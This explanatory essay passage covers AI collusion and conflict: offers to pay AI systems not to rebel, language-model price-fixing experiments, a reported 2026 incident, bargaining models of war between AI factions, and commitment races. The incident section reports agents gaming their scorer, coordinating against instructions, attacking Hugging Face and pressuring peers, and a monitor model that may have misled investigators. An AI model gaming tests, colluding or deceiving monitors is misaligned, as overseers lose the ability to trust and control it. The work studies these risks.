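A payment of $394 works out to a wage of about 10 cents a day. People could afford to pay much more, and promises of small payments are easier to believe. A system with an α 10,000 times smaller would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for superintelligent labor. Forethought recommends paying every running copy, because some copies may not care whether others get paid.

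The method fails when a system is more confident that it would win than that people would pay it, and it may have good reason to doubt the payment. In a discussion of *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, one participant asked how an AI could check that people had freed it, when they could be deceiving it or could wipe its memory and rerun the experiment. Forethought hopes that public commitments and a long record of payment would help. It also recommends starting with weaker systems, which have more reason to doubt that a rebellion would succeed.

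Yudkowsky and Soares think that few AI systems would be content with a small share. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they argue that a system with many goals is insatiable if even one of those goals is. People stop wanting oxygen once they have enough, for example, but they can always find more uses for wealth. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red might spend endless resources checking the color and preventing anyone from repainting the car. A contented AI could also destroy people's habitat as a side effect of gathering what it needed on Earth.

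Forethought answers that the preferences can be messy as long as the system tends to choose a likely modest wage over a less likely victory. Yudkowsky and Soares describe goals that might emerge without anyone intending them, while Forethought describes a tendency that developers would train in deliberately. Forethought thinks this target is broad and that developers can reward it accurately, but it is an open question whether such training would hold in a very capable system.

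Developers could also satisfy some of an AI system's wants as they find them. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that refusing harmless requests that are easy to satisfy needlessly turns a cooperative system into an adversary. It concedes that a system that also wants power might pursue it once its smaller wants are met, just as well-fed subjects have more time to organise a rebellion.

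A system may also hold back because it has a lot to lose. If failure costs it 100 in the original example, it joins only when

200 × *p* − 100 × (1 − *p*) > 1

which requires a chance of success above about 34%. If failure costs 1,000, the chance has to be above 83%. Regular wages would raise the cost of failure, because a system with years of savings would risk losing them along with its future pay.

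## What experiments and incidents show about collusion between AI systems

Nobody has run an experiment in which AI systems could take over anything that mattered. Researchers have instead studied price-fixing, a smaller kind of joint action against people. Sellers who all keep their prices high gain at their customers' expense, although each could earn more for a while by undercutting the rest. Economists can calculate the price that competition would produce, so they can measure how far AI sellers' prices are from it.

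In these experiments, each agent's goal is profit for its own firm, so even two copies of the same model have different goals. The experiments therefore show how readily rivals cooperate at a third party's expense, and whether being alike in other ways helps them cooperate.

### The pricing game

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language-model agents set prices for competing firms, one agent per firm. Both agents set their prices at the same time in each round, and each unit cost $1 to supply. Each agent saw its own prices, sales and profits and its rival's prices from up to 100 past rounds. The agents did not see the formula that turned prices into sales, and they could not send each other messages.

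With two sellers, the competitive price, at which neither can gain by changing its price alone, is about $1.47. A single owner of both would charge about $1.92. Keppo and colleagues measure collusion by how far the final price is above $1.47. They count a game as settled once the two prices stay within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row, and they stop every game after 1,000 rounds.

Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if they expect to meet again. Suppose the two systems in the server example play again and again, with 3 each for holding back, 5 for grabbing alone and 1 each if both grab, and that once anyone has grabbed, both grab forever. Let δ be the weight an agent gives the next round relative to the present one. Holding back is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ) in total, and grabbing now is worth 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

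δ ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

Both agents must meet this condition, so one impatient agent is enough to end the cooperation. If an agent has only a 50% chance of noticing the other's grab, the other's δ must be at least 0.67. Keppo and colleagues therefore expected collusion to weaken when the sellers differed in patience or access to data.

Each agent's prompt set its patience, δ. A patient agent had a δ of 0.95, and a short-sighted one had a δ of 0, meaning only the current round counted. The experiment ran ten games per condition with an openly available 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and five per condition with OpenAI's closed model GPT-5-mini. The table gives the average final price and its distance from $1.47.

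| The two sellers | DeepSeek model | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 (+22%) | $2.31 (+57%) |
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 (0%) | $1.05 (−29%) |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 (+10%) | $2.00 (+36%) |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's prices | $1.58 (+7%) | $2.09 (+42%) |
| Both patient, but one runs on a smaller model | $1.78 (+21%) | not tested |
| A patient language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 (+2%) | not tested |
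| A patient language model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | $1.58 (+8%) | not tested |

### Differences in patience, data and type of program

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience weaken collusion. The mixed pair, with one patient and one short-sighted agent, did end up less than half as far above the competitive price as the patient pair, but it also had one fewer agent with any reason to collude. It is fairer to compare the mixed pair with the average of the two matched pairs, one with two patient agents and one with two short-sighted agents. That average was 11%, against 10% for the mixed pair. By that measure, the number of patient agents mattered, and the difference in patience itself had almost no effect. With GPT-5-mini, however, the mixed pair reached 36%, against an average of 14% for the matched pairs.

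The identical patient pair of GPT-5-mini sellers charged $2.31, well above the $1.92 that would have earned them the most, and at that price too many customers stop buying. By the game's formula, two sellers each make about 0.24 per round if both charge $2.31 and about 0.33 if both charge $2.00. The pairs that differed in patience or data therefore probably earned more than the identical patient pair.

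Unequal data lowered the DeepSeek agents' prices more than unequal patience did. In one game, the agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60 and ignored the rival's attempts to lead prices up. The rival then settled at $1.55 and took some of the first agent's customers. Keppo and colleagues did not test a pair in which neither agent had the data, so it is unclear whether collusion weakened because the data were unequal or because information was missing.

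The best evidence that different kinds of AI systems fail to collude comes from pricing games that pair a language model with a Q-learning program. A Q-learning program keeps a table of how well each price has done in each situation and usually picks the best one, without using language. Earlier experiments found that two such programs learn to keep prices high together. Two patient language models do the same, but when one of each played together, prices failed to settle in any of the twenty games. The language model would hold its price steady to invite cooperation, the Q-learning program would jump to another price, and the language model would cut its own price in response.

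The Q-learning programs had little chance to adapt, however. One version could not learn during the game. The other had 1,000 rounds with its new partner, whereas in training the researchers had waited until its choices stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Its main problem was failing to recognise an invitation to collude. A capable AI system with unusual goals would not have this problem.

### More sellers

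Each seller added to a market is another AI agent with its own goal. Keppo and colleagues report that collusion weakens as more patient DeepSeek agents join, with prices 36% above the competitive level for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. But they measure every market against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, so these percentages are too low. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) calculates a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers, using the same demand formula and settings. The formula gives about 1.37 for three sellers and 1.31 for five.

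| Sellers | Final price | Above $1.47 | Above the competitive price for that number | Rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% | never |

On the corrected figures, four sellers colluded about as strongly as two. Three sellers settled on $2.00, the price a single owner of all three firms would charge. Collusion was slower with more sellers, and five never settled, but it took more sellers to protect customers than the original figures suggest.

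### Why a smaller partner did not break the cartel

When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version, the price stayed almost as high as with two equal models. Without messages, colluding sellers have to arrive at the same high price by watching each other's prices, and if both keep trying new ones, neither has a steady price to match. In the game the paper describes, the larger model changed its price 48 times in the first 344 rounds and the smaller one 83 times, so the smaller one had a steadier price to follow. Once the smaller model kept its price between $1.80 and $1.85, the larger one moved down to $1.75 and took slightly more of the customers without starting a price war.

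A difference in ability might stabilise collusion by making one system the leader and the other the follower, roles that can take the place of an agreement. The evidence that this happened is thin, though. The mixed-size pairs took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195, and their price was no higher. The account of the roles relies on one game and on the agents' written reasoning, which may not be what produced their prices.

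The two models are also both versions of Qwen, a family of open models, and both learned to reason from the same larger DeepSeek model. In the experiment, they had the same data and put the same weight on future payoffs. The result shows that a difference in size alone doesn't protect customers, but it provides little evidence about systems from different developers.

### Models from different companies

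Lee tested that directly, with cheap models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds and could not message each other. Some markets had four copies of one model, others had two copies each of two models, and one type had four different models. Lee ran 20 games of each kind and scored them by profit, where 0 is the profit competing sellers would earn and 1 is the profit a single owner would earn.

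The companies' models differed greatly even when they played only against copies of themselves. Claude markets scored 0.79, Gemini markets 0.72, DeepSeek markets 0.24 and GPT markets −0.15. In 14 of the 20 GPT games, prices drifted so high that customers left, which hurt buyers and sellers alike, so the GPT score does not reflect competition.

| Models in the market | Score | Average score of those models on their own |
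|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Overall, the mixed markets scored 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. Lee traces the pattern to habits of particular models. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, and both almost stopped changing their prices after about 30 rounds, so markets with Gemini tended to freeze at a higher price. Gemini sellers on their own sometimes froze at 3.00, which is too high even for a cartel. Claude sellers brought the price down to about 2.08, almost exactly the most profitable price for a single owner, so the two models colluded better together than either did alone.

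The market with four different models was much closer to competition. Its average price was 1.41, and half of its games ended near the competitive level. A wide enough variety of models may prevent collusion, but the GPT seller in this market could also explain the result. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 games with a GPT seller, compared with 102 of the 120 without one. Lee did not test three different models without GPT, so the effect of variety can't be separated from the effect of one erratic seller.

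In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied a different market and found that pairing models from different companies did not noticeably reduce collusion. Two firms, each playing for its own profit, decided how much to make of two products, and they could collude by each leaving one product to the other. The researchers graded every game from 0, for no sign of such a division, to 4, for a severe one, and ran 15 games for each pairing. Pairs on the same model averaged 2.80 with Gemini, 2.93 with GPT and 3.20 with Grok, a model from xAI. Pairs on different models averaged 2.93, 3.13 and 3.60.

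A model's own tendency to collude seems to matter more than whether its partner is the same model. In *PROVE* (2026), ten released models colluded in between 14% and 85% of episodes in one test environment. Claude Opus 4.6 performed best at the task and colluded in 82%. Training an open Qwen model on fewer than 200 interactions cut its rate to 1% without reducing its ability at the task. Because copies share their training, a change this large would affect every copy of a model, whether it reduced collusion or increased it.

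### What price-fixing leaves out

Price-fixing is easier than a takeover in several ways. The sellers meet every round, so one that cheats can expect to lose out later. After a successful takeover, there may be no next round to punish an ally that keeps everything. The sellers also ran no risk from informers, because none of these experiments rewarded an agent for exposing a cartel.

The sellers are also following their instructions to maximise long-run profit, which high prices help them do. Systems that attempted a takeover would have to act against the people who deploy them.

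Experiments in which researchers forbade collusion come a little closer to testing whether agents disobey, and their results conflict. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also gave their agents a written ban, but the average collusion grade across all pairings barely changed, from 3.10 to 3.02, and for pairs on GPT-5 Mini it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The same model complied in one market but not in the other, perhaps because dividing up products looks less like collusion than raising a price does.

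These experiments could also understate the danger. Lee used the cheapest model from each company, at its lowest reasoning setting. More capable systems that could talk to each other would have many more ways to collude.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face resembled a takeover more closely than price-fixing does, because the agents talked to each other, divided up complicated work and knowingly went beyond what their tasks allowed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading records of what the agents did and thought.

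On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep them apart. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into in the required way, and agents with such targets began looking for ways to fool the program that would score them. Some of them noticed one another, and one set up a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. On 11 July about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

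The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One sent out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but teach the group something. But the agents sometimes came into conflict, and by 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

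The joining condition helps to explain why so many took part. Each agent had the self-interested goal of passing its own test, but a trick that fools the scorer works for everyone who has it, so the agents did not have to compete for a limited reward. An agent with an impossible task also had little to lose by taking risks. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. The copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong describes one agent that stayed out after reasoning that the activity was malicious.

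The agents may have cooperated for other reasons. They generally tended to help their peers, and a researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained them to work with other agents in some circumstances. They may also have taken requests on the board for legitimate instructions. Their cooperation was aimed at passing a test, and METR did not investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

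In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The attack is some evidence against Hubinger's prediction that similar misaligned systems would hold back until they could win. But these agents had a reason to hurry, because their runs would end within days.

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single internal OpenAI model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. Sol's share was larger on the message board, at about 10% (122 of the 1,196 records found in a search for board activity). Sol agents may have been less willing to join the attack, or may have been running at different times.

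The investigators also relied heavily on Sol to read the records, which were too long for people to get through. They noticed that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. This is a small, real example of the problem with monitors that resemble the systems they watch.

The incident shows that many agents from one developer can coordinate on a large scale against instructions. It doesn't show whether their similarity caused this, because no comparable group of agents from several developers faced the same impossible tasks with the same chance to communicate. In the pricing experiments, where researchers made that kind of comparison, mixing agents from different companies made little difference on average.

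## How different goals turn into war

Two goal-blocs that want different things have a reason to compete for resources, but that alone doesn't give them a reason to fight. War destroys part of what they are competing for, so both would do better to agree on a division that reflects their relative strength. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments ever fail to reach such a deal. Political scientists have since built on his answer, and some researchers now apply it to AI systems.

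### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are dividing a stock of computing power, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A would win with probability *p*. War would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, as fractions of the whole prize. Fighting is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, so both prefer peace if A's share is between

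*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>

If *p*, A's chance of winning, is 0.6 and each side's loss from fighting is 0.1, then fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the computing power is better for both. The width of this bargaining range is the sum of the two losses, so as long as war causes some loss, there is always a deal that both sides prefer to fighting.

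The range narrows as the two sides' goals move apart, because Fearon measures the costs of war against what each side stands to gain. Suppose a war would do 10 units of damage to each side, by its own standards. If the difference between winning and losing is worth 100 to each, the cost is 0.1 of the stakes. If their goals overlap so much that the difference is worth only 20, the cost is 0.5, and B would rather let A have everything than fight. If they share a goal, they have nothing to fight over.

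War may also do unusually little harm to a goal-bloc made of copies, since a destroyed copy loses little by its own standards if the others carry on. If each side's losses from war were 0.02, the bargaining range would run only from 0.58 to 0.62. A narrow range is easier to miss, and Fearon suggests it makes the other obstacles to a deal worse.

### Secrets and bluffs

If the two sides disagree about who would win, there can be no deal that both prefer to war. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. If A thinks its chance of winning is 0.6 and B thinks its own is 0.7, A will not accept less than 0.5 and B will not accept less than 0.6, which adds up to more than there is to divide. With these losses, no deal is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 1.2.

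Rational opponents who disagreed about their odds of winning would know that they couldn't both be right. They could pool their information and agree on the odds, but Fearon points out that each also wants the best possible terms. A weak side gains by looking strong, and a side planning a surprise loses by revealing it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought an immediate attack had an even chance of success. Japan knew much more about both armies, but the Russians would not have believed its boasts, and telling them the plan of attack could have ruined it.

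A war can also start when the two sides agree on the odds. Suppose both put A's chance at 0.6, but A doesn't know how much a war would hurt B. It thinks there is a 60% chance that B's cost is 0.3 and a 40% chance that it is 0.1. B would accept a demand for 0.7 in either case. It would accept a demand for 0.9 only if its cost is 0.3, and otherwise it would fight. The larger demand is worth

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

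to A, so A makes it and takes a 40% risk of war. B could announce that its cost is low, but it would have said the same if its cost were high, so A learns nothing. Fearon shows that announcements that cost nothing leave both the demand and the risk of war unchanged. To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined side would not dare to do, such as mobilising its forces, and that can itself bring on the war.

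Whether A ends up at war depends on a fact it could not have known. *War Is in the Error Term* therefore argues that explaining an individual war is much like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon's model can show which conditions make war more likely, but it can't predict which disputes will end in war.

Language models can already keep their public stance apart from their private reasoning. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had models play rival states in simulated nuclear crises. Google's Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, Anthropic's Claude in 14% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in none. In one game, Gemini wrote that it could separate its "public ideological fervor" from its "private pragmatic calculations". The models were playing roles in invented crises, so these results are weak evidence of what they would do to pursue goals of their own.

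AI systems might also be able to prove their claims in ways that governments can't. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggest that two systems could make copies of themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report back only what the bargain requires, such as each side's chance of winning, without revealing the secret weapon behind it. Being able to prove strength can also put pressure on systems that stay silent, because once the strongest prove theirs, the strongest of the rest do the same to avoid being taken for weak. This pressure can fail when the proof would show an enemy where to strike. Clifton and colleagues think a system could then reveal its secrets if the other side has bound itself not to exploit them.

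All of this requires AI systems to read one another, which present systems can't do reliably. Hammond and colleagues note that even systems that could may have strategic reasons to keep information private.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) expects the odds in a war between AI systems and people to be unusually hard to judge, because scores on AI tests don't translate into a chance of victory, such a war would have no precedent, and AI systems often behave unpredictably in new conditions. These points also apply to wars among AI factions. Uncertainty alone doesn't prevent a deal, since two sides with the same rough estimate can still agree on terms. War becomes more likely when their estimates differ, and Goldstein expects AI systems and people to reach different estimates because they analyse evidence differently. Two factions that run on the same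 base model would probably analyse evidence alike, even if fine-tuning had given them different goals, which would make war between them less likely.

### Promises that the other side can't trust

Even when neither side has secrets, a deal fails if one side will have a reason to break it later. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. In the pricing experiments, sellers could keep prices high because they expected to meet again, but a gunslinger who is killed can't retaliate.

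Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if B did, and war costs each side 0.1, as before. A will attack if its share is below 0.65, and B will attack if A's share is above 0.55, so no division prevents an attack. This happens whenever the advantage of striking first, here 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.3, is larger than the two sides' combined costs, here 0.2.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages on this scale have often caused wars by themselves. He notes that even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overestimated the advantage of attacking, they did not reason this way. He thinks such advantages mostly make other causes of war worse. The danger could be greater for AI factions if a cyberattack could disable a rival before it could respond, but it's unclear whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage.

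#### A rival that is about to get stronger

A sudden shift in power can also start a war that both sides would prefer to avoid. Suppose A and B will divide a prize worth 1 in each of ten equal periods. The winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on, and each side loses 0.1 for every period that remains. A's chance of winning is 0.5 now, but after the first period it will fall to 0.1 and stay there.

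If A fights now, it gets

10 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 4.0

If A waits, the most B can give it in the first period is everything. From the second period on, B would rather fight than leave A more than 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so waiting gives A at most

1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

A therefore fights. It knows B's strength and goals perfectly, and so does B.

A war now is also worth 4.0 to B. If A got 0.45 in every period, peace would be worth 4.5 to A and 5.5 to B. B would promise this, but A has no reason to believe it. Once A's chance of winning has fallen to 0.1, fighting is worth nothing to A, so B could keep almost everything without provoking a war. As Fearon puts it, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it fears a later attack.

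*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the general rule that peace breaks down if the rising side's gain in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the whole prize minus what the two sides could get by fighting. In the example, the surplus is 10 − 4 − 4 = 2. B could secure 4.0 by fighting now and 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 by fighting one period later, a gain of 3.2, so peace breaks down. If A's chance fell by only 0.05 per period, B could secure 9 × 0.45 = 4.05 one period later, a gain of only 0.05, and the two could keep the peace.

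The speed of the shift therefore matters a lot, and Goldstein gives reasons to expect AI systems to gain power quickly. Training with more data and computing power makes them steadily more capable, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may speed up their own improvement. He treats people as the declining side, but one AI faction could also decline relative to another. If different developers train the factions, a breakthrough by one could suddenly leave the others relatively weaker. Copies that receive the same upgrades at the same time would keep their relative strength, even if they were rivals with self-regarding goals.

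A rising side can sometimes avoid war by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon notes that in the old European balance of power, rivals expected a state that gained territory to allow them gains in compensation, and it sometimes did. An AI faction that found a better training method could similarly share it with its rival, giving up its lead to avoid an attack.

A rising power could also try to show that it would not abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage over another. The second state doesn't know whether the first would use that advantage to violate its sovereignty, and has to decide beforehand whether to attack. In this model, a rising power with harmless goals could avoid war by proving they are harmless. In the ten-period example, A already knows B's goals and attacks anyway, because B would have every reason to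 use its new strength. Knowing a rival's goals prevents this kind of war only if those goals are reassuring.

#### When the deal itself shifts power

Some deals are hard to make because they would change the balance of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two went to war. Goldstein expects similar disputes over whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether people can switch them off, because any compromise would make one side stronger.

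For AI factions, computing power would be both the prize and a means of fighting. Fearon argues that such a prize leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer sharply changes the odds of winning. Factions can hand over computing power a little at a time and adjust the terms as they go. But the right to self-improvement may be harder to divide, since a small concession could lead to a large gain.

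#### Binding promises

AI systems may be better than governments at making binding promises. Clifton and colleagues describe a "value handshake", in which two systems build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, much like the mergers Wei Dai had in mind. In the ten-period example, a successor that gave A 0.45 in every period would remove the reason for war.

But they give three reasons why this might fail. Building a transparent successor may take time, during which a less careful rival could pull ahead. AI systems may be able to start a destructive war before they can build such a successor or examine one another. And some systems may be so complex that nobody can verify what they would do. The first two reasons suggest that the early period, when several systems are powerful but still opaque, would be the most dangerous.

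The ability to make credible promises can also do harm, because a system that can credibly promise peace can credibly threaten war too. Clifton and colleagues warn that this could encourage it to commit to carrying out threats more often. Two systems could also commit too early to incompatible demands.

Broken promises may explain long wars better than secrets do. Powell points out that after a few years of fighting, both sides usually know each other's strength and determination well. Yet of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. If AI factions learn about one another quickly, wars caused by secrets could be short, while a war fought because a peace deal can't be trusted could continue until one side is beaten.

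### Prizes that can't be divided

Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, seem to allow only one owner. Fearon thought such prizes rarely explain war, because rivals can usually offer money or other concessions, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

Suppose A and B are copies that each want to run on the same server, and neither gets anything from taking turns. If the server is worth 1 to each, A's chance of winning a war, *p*, is 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, then war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Both would prefer a lottery that A wins with probability 0.6, which is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. But the loser might refuse to give up the server. Powell concludes that a prize that can't be divided is another problem of trust, since both sides always do better with a lottery that has the same odds as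 the war, if they can be held to the result. AI systems that could bind themselves to the result would not need to fight over such a prize.

The same reasoning covers systems that want all or nothing. Suppose each system values a share by its square, so half the prize is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. A would need at least 0.71 of the prize to prefer peace, because 0.71² is about 0.5, and B would need at least 0.55. No division gives both enough, but the lottery is still better for both than war. Goals like these make it much more important that AI systems can keep their promises.

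### Values that favour harm

So far, each side has wanted to avoid the damage of war and cared only about its own outcome. Clifton and colleagues describe systems for which this may not be true. A spiteful system values the other side's losses, and an unforgiving one would rather punish a rival indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred terms.

If each side subtracts half of the other's result from its own, the range of divisions that neither would reject in favour of war shrinks from 0.5–0.7 in the original example to about 0.57–0.63. If each subtracts the whole of the other's result, only 0.6 remains. If each side instead cares about the other and adds half of the other's result to its own, the range widens to 0.3–0.9.

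Clifton and colleagues think extreme spite is unlikely, but they worry that training could produce milder forms. If developers reward the AI agents that score best relative to the others, an agent can do well by harming its competitors. Systems that learn from people's behaviour could also pick up human biases that lead to conflict. The researchers therefore suggest finding and removing the training environments that reward spiteful behaviour.

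Being similar would not protect AI systems from this kind of conflict. If a million copies all learned to enjoy their rivals' losses, and each saw the others as rivals, they would be harder to reconcile than a million systems with different but harmless goals.

### Which differences matter

The ten-period example shows how the gap between two goals interacts with a shift in power. The next table repeats the example with different costs of war. A higher cost can mean that war is more destructive, or that the goals are closer together and there is less to win.

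| Cost of war to each side, per period | A fights now | The most A can get by waiting | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 2.35 | Fights |
| 0.10 | 4.0 | 2.80 | Fights |
| 0.15 | 3.5 | 3.25 | Fights |
| 0.20 | 3.0 | 3.70 | Waits |

Halving the stakes doubles the cost of war relative to them, from 0.10 to 0.20, which is enough to prevent the war. Slowing the shift in power to 0.05 per period also prevents it, even if the goals stay as far apart as before. Goals set the stakes of a dispute, but secrecy and shifting power largely determine whether it ends in war. Two AI factions with very different goals can live in peace if they can judge each other's strength and neither is about to pull ahead. Factions with only slightly different goals are safer in most conditions, but a large enough jump in power can still make them fight.

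*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* similarly argues that states' inability to trust each other's promises, more than the secrets they keep, creates a significant risk of war before one of them develops superintelligence.

How alike the systems are in other ways also affects how far a war escalates. Goldstein argues that opponents keep wars limited by recognising the same natural stopping points, such as a coastline, a ban on nuclear weapons or the line between soldiers and civilians. In his illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only for a side that is more than 50% sure the other will do the same. It is easier to be that sure when both sides have similar things to lose. AI factions might be able to spare each other's data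 centres, for instance, while AI systems and people might not manage a similar limit because they have no equivalent targets.

Goldstein wants AI systems to be like humans, so that the two sides judge the odds of winning alike and share stopping points in a war. He also suggests building AI systems with many different architectures, so that they struggle to act together against people. But by his own reasoning, AI systems that think in very different ways would also be more likely to misjudge one another's strength and less able to limit a war among themselves.

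## Commitment races and clashing bargaining rules

In the bargaining model of war, each side accepts any deal that is better for it than fighting. A system that can bind itself to a demand may reject such a deal, even if neither side has secrets or is about to get stronger. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo described how this could end in disaster.

### Why it pays to commit first

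His argument starts from the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The numbers below are illustrative, with A's result first.

| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, grabbing is the better choice whatever the other side does, but in Chicken, the best choice depends on the other driver. A should go straight if B will swerve, and swerve if B will go straight. So if A throws its steering wheel out of the window and B sees this, B's best reply is to swerve, and A wins.

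Kokotajlo applies this to agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how a situation came about. He calls such agents both "bullies" and "cowards" because they threaten others whenever they expect to gain from it and give in to credible threats. Concern for reputation usually keeps them from giving in. A child who hands over his lunch money once, for example, will probably have to do it again. But if the stakes are high enough, giving in once can still be the better option.

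Throwing out the wheel becomes dangerous when A can't see whether B has already done the same. Let *q* be the chance that it has, and suppose that B will otherwise swerve. A's expected payoff is (1 − *q*) − 10*q* if it throws out the wheel and −*q* if it keeps it, so A should throw it out if *q* is below 10%. If each driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has thrown out its wheel, both throw out their wheels and crash.

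For AI systems, moving first depends mostly on who learns about whom, and less on clock time. A system that works out a rival's commitment by studying its code has in effect seen the rival commit first, and it will adapt. Thinking about a rival is therefore risky, because the system may discover something that makes it give in. More thought leads to wiser commitments, but Kokotajlo expects the fear of coming second to make systems commit much too early. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns with a growing pot of money and either can end the game by taking most of it. Together they do best by letting the pot grow, but each wants to take the money before the other does.

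### Kokotajlo's objections and replies

Kokotajlo considers the objection that advanced systems would see the danger and choose better commitments. He replies that systems are under pressure to commit early, when they know least, and that even a system wiser than people could then make a mistake nobody has anticipated.

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, but he expects people to be a poor guide to how AI systems will behave, because people can hardly bind themselves at all. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't have gone through with it, but an AI system could alter its own code so that it would. Other systems could find its threats easier to believe, and it might be harder to punish than a person. A good reputation may also protect it less if it expects powerful rivals to exploit any sign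 of weakness. And people do make brutal threats, especially where no authority can stop them.

Kokotajlo hopes that an AI that falls for this argument would fall for so many other reasons to act in haste that it could never become dangerous, but he wouldn't count on it. When he wrote the essay, he wasn't certain that commitment races were a big problem, but by September 2020 he considered them one of the most important things to think about.

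### Two fair rules that add up to a fight

In Kokotajlo's example of a collision, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. Neither wants to exploit anybody, but they disagree about where a fair request becomes bullying. Years later they meet and find that they have committed themselves to all-out war.

The two standards in his example come from bargaining theory. The Nash solution picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get from any deal.

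Suppose A and B divide 10 units of computing power. A can use at most 6 units, and without a deal both get nothing. The Nash solution gives each of them 5, because 5 × 5 = 25 is the largest possible product of their shares. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the units in proportion to the most each could get, which is 6 for A and 10 for B, so A gets 3.75 and B gets 6.25.

If A insists on the Nash solution and B on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A demands 5 units and B demands 6.25, which together exceed the 10 available by 1.25. If each has committed to fight anyone who asks for more than its own rule allows, they fight over those 1.25 units and lose all 10.

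Both rules are reasonable, but they disagree about whether A's limit should matter when A can still use 5 units. The limit makes no difference under the Nash solution, while the other rule says A should get less because the most it could have received is smaller.

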